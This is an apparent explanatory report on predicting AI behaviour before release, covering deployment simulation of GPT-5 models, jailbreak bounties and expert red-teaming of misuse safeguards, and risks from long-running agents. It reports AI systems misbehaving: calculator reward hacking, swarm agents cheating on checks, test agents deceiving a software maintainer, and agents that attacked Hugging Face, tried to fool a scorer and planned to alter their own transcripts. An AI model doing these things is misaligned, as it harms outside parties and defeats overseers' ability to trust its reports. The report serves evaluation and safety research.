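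Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial tests altogether. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in service, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
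4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, write a fixed set of grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare.

If a user asked last month's model to explain a contract, next month's model is given the same request, and the user doesn't see the new reply. The messages come from real use, so they are just as varied, and they contain few signs of a test. A detector labelled 5.12% of GPT-5.2's simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

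The researchers applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about using a tool, with another model as the grader. For three of the releases, they made the forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after release. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release.

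### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers tested how well the simulation predicted whether a problem would get better or worse. They compared it with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, but could do so only for prohibited content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

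The simulation predicted large changes well and had a clear advantage over Challenging Prompts, though 13 cases are not many. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where every model had scored a perfect zero and the test could no longer detect any change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times, which is little better than chance, and Challenging Prompts was right nine times.

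Forecasting the actual rate is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
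| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though the rate tripled. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so a forecaster who copied last year's rates would also get a high correlation.

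The researchers ran this comparison too. Their simplest rival forecast assumed that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. They scored both forecasts with the negative log-likelihood, which for a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A lower score means that the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 on a test for an improvement). Its largest shortfall was on fabricated facts, where it forecast that the rate would fall by more than half but the rate rose. The next largest was on calculator hacking. Its better forecast for lying about tools offset only part of these losses.

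A forecast of no change is accurate when rates change little, as they did in about half of the categories. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight. Developers most need warning of these larger changes, which a no-change forecast can never provide.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Their automated search found calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

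The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much worse. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 21 times higher. It also predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference from its real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the worst error would have shrunk from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the next forecasts should be much more accurate, but confirming this will require a new release.

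Another source of error will be harder to remove. Rates of misbehaviour changed while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, so a forecast that is accurate for launch week can be wrong a month later. Some of this variation probably came from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. The researchers assumed that it would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, finding none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations rules out new kinds more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. This threshold is nearly seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because the search cannot detect a pattern from a single case. On the illustrative service with a billion messages a day, a new misbehaviour just under the threshold would occur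 almost 29,000 times a day. The only evidence that ten cases are enough is that the search found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Simulating the tools

Past use is harder to recreate in a test for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, which the developer has on record, while an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original use. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

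Williams and colleagues instead had another model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator makes up a plausible result. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the original result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run commands
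- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. The simulation also reproduced GPT-5.4's real rates of misbehaviour fairly well when GPT-5.4 was the agent.

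This is encouraging for the hardest kind of traffic, but the judge and the simulator were versions of the same model, and a stronger agent may notice flaws that the judge missed. According to Gonzales, OpenAI acknowledged in its December account that inconsistent tool results can reveal a simulation even when it is built on real conversations. Reproducing the known behaviour of GPT-5.4 is also easier than forecasting that of a new model. The section on agents discusses whether simulated tools can stand in for real ones over long sequences of actions.

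### Can outsiders do the same?

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour in those replies with the models' rates in real use.

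Forecasts from the old conversations were more accurate than one might expect, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the truth. The exercise also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations dated from 2023, before that model existed. In Williams and colleagues' version, which covered three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with the old conversations and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's tests. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a grader can't easily detect it without the chain of thought.

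The forecasts were far worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and multi-step tasks, such as misreporting finished work. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. These conversations contain very little that resembles a coding agent's work.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found something wrong with their WildChat replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that this may be because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. If so, the agreement is little evidence about deception or resistance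 to oversight. GPT-5.4 may also have been biased when grading models from OpenAI, its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll tried replacing it with another OpenAI model, but that doesn't fully address the concern.

More recent public data would help tests predict behaviour in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from staff at Transluce, a research organisation. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. These figures describe models already in use, but the same sessions could serve as starting points for simulating how new models would behave.

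Outside assessors can also examine how well tests predict a model's behaviour in use. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would host assessors from four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This would provide independent evidence about the gap between tests and use, where the evidence so far comes mainly from OpenAI's study of its own models.

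### What old conversations leave out

Deployment simulation assumes that people will use the new model roughly as they used the old one. This is reasonable for a modest upgrade, but much less so when a model gains a new tool or becomes good enough for work that nobody gave its predecessor. Developers would most like to forecast a model's behaviour in these cases, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps.

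The main study also excluded business customers, people who had opted out of sharing data, programmers who connect to the models directly, and every conversation with an attached file. A low rate of misbehaviour in the remaining conversations may not hold for, say, a law firm that regularly uploads contracts.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out what happens when the user reacts. Simulating further turns made no meaningful difference in the researchers' early experiments, which suggests that one reply is enough to estimate the average rate of everyday faults. One reply is unlikely to be enough to predict what happens when a person keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model complies, or when someone's attachment to a chatbot deepens over months. The forecast for emotional reliance was one of the weaker ones, at a third of the real rate, which may be related to this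 limitation.

Tests still cannot predict rare failures, for the reasons given in the previous section. Even for common failures, graders must be able to recognise misbehaviour, and to detect deception they often rely on the model's written reasoning. If models stop writing down their intentions, the forecast and the check after release will miss the same cases, so the two may agree perfectly even though both are wrong.

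### From waiting for evidence to checking a forecast

Developers can now assess a property before release if it shows up in a single reply, in the kinds of conversation people already have, often enough to count and clearly enough for a grader to recognise. Made-up facts, false claims about using tools and most prohibited content in everyday chat meet these conditions. Until recently, developers lacked good forecasts of these rates because nobody had built a suitable test. A developer can now predict before launch that a model will make about 200 false claims about using tools per 100,000 replies, and check the prediction within weeks. The GPT-5.4 study measured the rates between one and three weeks after release.

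How much a developer can conclude from a forecast depends on the margin between the forecast and the claimed limit. If forecasts can be off by a factor of five, a forecast of 200 reasonably supports a claim that the rate will stay below 1,000, but gives almost no support to a claim that it will stay below 250. The calculator-hacking error was larger than a factor of five, so the check after release is still necessary.

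Developers can already simulate much of the work that coding agents do, but they have not yet shown that forecasts from these simulations hold for new models on real systems. Neither last month's conversations nor a single new reply contains the evidence needed to predict catastrophic failures, what determined attackers will do, or effects that build up over months.

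## Can resistance to misuse be verified before release?

Replaying old conversations shows how a model treats people who mostly want ordinary help. But someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent will respond to a refusal by rewording the request, looking up what has worked for others, or switching to another company's model.

Misuse resistance can mean any of three claims, which are easy to run together:

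- The safeguards hold against a stated effort, for example 50 experts with 40 hours each.
- The safeguards hold against everyone who will try.
- Real misuse stays low.

A developer can test whether a system resists a stated amount of expert effort by hiring experts to try to misuse it. If they fail, that is only weak evidence that the system would resist everyone, since the test covers only the people who took part and the methods they thought of. The test also can't show whether real misuse will stay low, because that depends on how many people want to do harm, what other tools they have, and what they manage to do with the system's answers.

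OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which attacker a test represents, how much effort it allowed and exactly which safeguards were active. Testing with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts, and an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is.

### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a list of rules, the "constitution", which allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals.

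Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first trial, a closed bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). Participants received ten forbidden questions and tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer them while it was protected by a prototype of the classifiers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic was looking for a universal one, which works across many harmful requests. To qualify, a jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all ten questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

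That criterion is strict and favours the defence, because a participant could have extracted several dangerous answers and still have failed. The result also depends on what counts as an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) instructs the grader to check whether a reply covers enough topics from a prepared list, in the right context and with concrete steps.

The public challenge then ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 on a demonstration version of the same model. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers took part in over 300,000 chats, and four teams earned $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. Anthropic counts one of these jailbreaks as fully universal.

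Invited participants spent three thousand hours over two months attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, while public attacks on its successor produced one within a week. This doesn't show that a crowd is better at finding jailbreaks than a selected group, because Anthropic had revised the classifiers in between, partly to stop them refusing so many harmless questions. Still, the prototype's result did not mean that its successor would withstand a week of public attacks.

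Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. In the second generation, a detector that uses little computing power reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which sees both sides of the conversation. This adds about 1% to computing costs. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system.

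One success in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.4 in 100,000 if it is treated like an ordinary failure rate. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random. An attacker who finds a working method will use it again, and the success rate for them and anyone they tell may rise from almost zero to almost 100%. The effort needed to find the first working method is therefore more informative than the share of attempts that fail.

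A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker than it seems. Some techniques that worked against the first generation damaged the model's reasoning, lowering its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. The damage varied a lot between techniques, though, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Measuring safeguards in hours and dollars

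The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, times how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that they had found one in every system they had tested, but that the time needed had risen. For two leading models released six months apart, it rose from 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, to more than seven hours, which included inventing a new technique.

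Both figures concern biological misuse, which some companies defend against especially well. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other models, and safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass. More capable models were not noticeably more robust. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

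The institute's more recent results are less encouraging. When it tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same tests, reports that finding the jailbreak took about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

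Hours of expert time are a sensible unit for claiming that safeguards withstand a stated amount of effort, because they don't suggest that the safeguards are unbeatable. But the experts are much better at finding jailbreaks than most people who would misuse a model, and the measurement records whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answer. Automation can also make these figures outdated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break may no longer be much of a barrier.

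Resistance to misuse can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers estimated that no universal jailbreak was available for less than $14,000. This claim is clear about the level of effort it covers, but it gives limited assurance against attackers willing to spend more. A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker, but probably not a gang that expects a $500,000 ransom.

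### Why a stated effort is not everyone

Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them spends ten hours seriously trying to misuse it. Those 1,000 people would spend 10,000 hours in total, over three times the effort in Anthropic's closed bounty. Even if the developer paid for 10,000 hours of testing, the testers would not be representative of real attackers. Real attackers can study the finished product for as long as it stays on sale. Only one of them has to be skilled, since the rest can copy the method. Some would rather keep a working jailbreak than report it for a reward.

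According to FAR.AI's figures, someone who fails to misuse Fable 5 can get comparable help from a weaker competitor for less than $300. Fable 5's resistance is still a real property of the model, but a developer can't infer from it that fewer attacks will happen.

However, defences can do better in use than in a test, because real attackers can lose their accounts or go to prison, while testers rarely risk anything, and a developer can respond while attackers are still experimenting. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a continuing bounty and invites reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on public forums. With arrangements like these, a developer can claim that it will notice and fix a jailbreak quickly, instead of claiming that nobody will get through. The evidence that it can do so has to come from real use.

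Fixed test sets can't verify resistance to misuse before release, because they contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI reports that, on its set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra itself refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further safeguards supplement the model's own refusals. That is a large improvement against known methods, but the attackers who matter most will look for methods outside the set.

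The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the difference between finding no jailbreak before release and establishing that none exists. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking. On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using the model, which Anthropic understood to be because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

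Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, the claim about a stated effort still held, because the technique was not universal. But someone outside the test had found a way past the safeguards, and the government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it suspects perfect resistance is not currently possible.

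More testing would reduce some of this uncertainty, but testing is expensive. The rest cannot be removed before release, even in principle, because nobody can test a model against attack methods that have not been invented yet.

### Misuse that came to light

Evidence about real misuse comes mainly from companies that monitor their own services and from agencies that help the victims. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Its staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, traced the operation, closed accounts as they found them, and alerted victims and the authorities.

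In this case the safeguards did not stop the attackers at first, and monitoring caught them later. Anthropic could not have learned from any test before release that this group would choose its product, or which organisations it would attack.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. In October 2025 it wrote that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up methods they already had. Both companies can report only what they detect, so the number of cases doesn't show how common misuse is.

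A developer can also search its own records for successful jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. The company then reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. Evidence from actual use is the right kind to support the claim that misuse stays low, and a test can't supply it. Its strength depends on whether the review would have recognised a jailbreak that the classifiers had missed.

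Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for computer security, announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC explained that attackers had taken software that security professionals built to test their own defences and combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

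Attackers don't have to defeat the best safeguards on the market, which limits what a single company's tests can establish. They can run an open model on their own computers, where its developer can't watch or intervene. They can also get access to a company's model through a reseller, who routes their requests through other people's accounts.

### How much harm did the model add?

An attack that used AI might have happened anyway. The harm that a model adds can be written roughly as

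added harm ≈ N × b × (H₁ − H₀)

Here N is the number of people who try to use the model for some kind of attack, b is the share who get past its safeguards, H₁ is the average harm they cause with its help, and H₀ is the average harm the same people would have caused with their next best option. Jailbreak tests estimate b for a particular kind of attacker. N becomes known only after release, and then only partly. Threat reports contain information about H₁ but can't measure H₀, because nobody sees what the attackers would have done without the model.

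Experiments before release can estimate part of the difference between H₁ and H₀. The AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean a success rate of about 34% for the group using AI models. The effect is substantial, but a feasible plan is far from a weapon, and the volunteers did not intend to build one.

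H₀ also changes over time. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating hacking jailbreaks that starts from how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating made before release can therefore become outdated even if neither the model nor the jailbreak changes.

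The NCSC's announcement suggests a small difference between H₁ and H₀ for any single attack. The weaknesses that attackers exploited were not new, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A gang that goes from attacking three companies a month to attacking 30 does far more damage without learning anything new. Lower costs may also bring in people who would not have bothered otherwise, which would raise N.

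Even so, a rise in AI-assisted attacks could partly come from existing attackers switching to AI tools. Three weeks before the announcement, British officials were warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). To estimate how many attacks AI added, researchers would need the total number of attacks before and after, and a way to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed that autumn.

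### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer could try to avoid having to predict what attackers will do by making sure that the model has no dangerous capabilities, since no jailbreak can extract an ability that a model lacks. To check this, the developer could turn off the safeguards, help the model in every way it can, and test whether it still fails at dangerous tasks. This is a good argument because a model's capabilities are much easier to test than what every possible attacker might do. It is especially attractive for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't recall the models after release.

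The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been open for anyone to download since November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability grew as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and three attempts at each to write a program that would exploit the flaw and take control.

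| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The scores for the two other models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and the removal took away only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The released model can still exploit four out of five of these flaws.

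Hacking may be the hardest case for removing harmful training data, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Dangerous biology may be easier to remove cleanly because it overlaps less with most people's everyday requests. The AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that removing some harmful data can prevent a model from learning a harmful skill while leaving useful ones intact, but considers it unclear how precise and effective the method is.

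Low scores would need careful checking too. According to OpenAI's playbook, letting a model use 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59% in one of the institute's simulated network attacks, and performance was still rising at 100 million. With open weights, attackers can also train the model further on the missing material. A convincing test would have to include such training, and would be valid only for the amount of retraining the testers could afford.

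Moonshot's stated goal is more modest. It aims not to release open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A company can check this before release by running the same tests on both. However, the developers of the closed models can block requests and ban accounts. NIST reports that when British and American government testers tried the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. An open model can therefore give attackers more help than a closed one even if it is less capable.

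## Can the behaviour of long-running agents be verified before release?

A long-running agent, which pursues a task through many steps using tools that can change the outside world, can do harm even when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, it may delete the wrong files or submit a form it should have left alone. Developers can measure how often this happens on a given kind of task, but the measurements become less informative as tasks get longer. In 2026, several tests also caused the kind of harm they were supposed to predict.

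### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

Tests can follow only a tiny fraction of the paths an agent could take through a task with thousands of steps, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. If it deletes a folder at step 3, it has to do every later step without that folder. With ten plausible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible paths after five steps. A chatbot's answer to a single question is easier to test, because a tester can send the same question a thousand times and compare the answers.

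Long tasks are also slow to test. A developer can run many agents in parallel, but each one has to work through the early steps before it reaches the later ones. Testers can skip the early steps by starting an agent from a saved record of an earlier run, but the new model might not have reached the same situation by itself.

In a task that lasts hours or days, something usually goes wrong that no test designer planned for, such as a website going down or a password expiring. The agent's response probably matters more for safety than its behaviour when everything works. In its technical report on a break-in by its own agents, described below, OpenAI writes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. An agent that keeps looking for ways around a crashed program can also find a way around an access restriction.

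Agents can use their tools to cheat on tests. NIST has built software to search its old test transcripts for cheating.

### How small risks add up

If an agent has probability p of doing something unauthorised at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one unauthorised act in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 5% over 500 steps and 39% over 5,000.

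A rate of that size is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). This figure is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower. A completion also isn't always one step.

For a 5,000-step task to have less than a 1% risk of failure, the failure rate per step has to stay below about 2 in a million. By the rule of three, a developer would need 1.5 million steps, or 300 complete tasks, without a failure to show this. A developer can afford that for one kind of task, but it gets expensive if every kind of task and every set of permissions needs 300 clean runs, repeated whenever the model changes.

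### Failures come in clusters

The formula assumes that each step carries the same risk whatever happened before. In real tasks, one bad situation can lead to many bad acts.

An agent that commits an unauthorised act on 1 in 10,000 steps averages one such act per two tasks of 5,000 steps. Suppose it misbehaves only after losing access to a tool it needs, which happens in one task in 100, and then commits 50 unauthorised acts. The average is the same, but all the acts fall in 1% of tasks. A developer who ran 50 test tasks would have a 60% chance of seeing no unauthorised acts. If the acts instead occurred independently at each step, about 20 of the 50 tasks would contain at least one.

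Short tests can also underestimate risk. If the risk of an unauthorised act is 1 in 10,000 per step while work goes well but 1 in 100 per step while something blocks the agent, 200 blocked steps give an 87% chance of at least one such act. Tests in which nothing blocks the agent for long would not measure the higher rate.

Other agents make the dependence stronger. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Teammates shared a record of their submissions and could cheat to pass an automatic check. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working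 alone.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Telling agents that passing the visible tests is enough encourages cheating, so the absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The increase after exposure is harder to attribute to that instruction, because the experiments varied what the agents had seen. A developer therefore can't assume that the cheating rate measured for one agent will hold for a team.

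### Realistic tests can do real harm

The most informative test of an agent would give it real tools, real accounts and the open internet to see whether it does anything wrong, but any harm it did would be real. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, objects to letting an AI break the law to measure how far it would go. But, as Anthropic argued in a statement quoted by PBS, developers test before release because they don't yet know what a model can do. They can't be sure in advance that a realistic test will be harmless.

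The UK's AI Security Institute encountered this problem in the summer of 2026, when agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online during one of its safety evaluations, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. According to *Rogue Agents*, an account by the security company Evoke Security, the testers had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic and had turned off the models' safety classifiers. The agents submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented online identities to deceive its maintainer, and contacted other real people. They had not been told what was off limits, which makes the result less damning for the models, but the people they contacted had not agreed to take part in a test.

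A sealed test avoids this but is less realistic. Simulated tools work fairly well for short stretches of coding, but over a long task they have to stay consistent, so that a file deleted at step 40 is still missing at step 4,000. A simulator that makes a noticeable mistake once in 1,000 results on average has less than a 1% chance of producing 5,000 without one. After the first mistake, the agent may infer that its actions have no real consequences.

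As a compromise, the agent can work with real tools while another program monitors it for dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders as long as the classifier recognises the attempt. It also ends the experiment early, so testers learn that the agent tried to leave but not what it would have done outside.

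### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents occurred during testing, training or internal use, not in products customers were using. Some of the models were already on sale in another form, and others were unreleased.

In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

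OpenAI let two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it, rather than for the answers themselves. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the group.

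The attack was a correlated failure on a large scale. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board in one time window joined in. If each agent had independently had a 1% probability of joining, about five would have done so. Testing agents one at a time could not have produced the message board or the attack.

The agents also undermined the evidence that testers rely on by working out ways to alter their own transcripts. They did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found the hidden text. At least 20% of the agents in MINT Research's dataset expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. They reasoned about deceiving an imagined grader, not a person, but an altered transcript would also mislead a person who read it.

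In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports about 17,600 recorded agent actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed any software it shipped.

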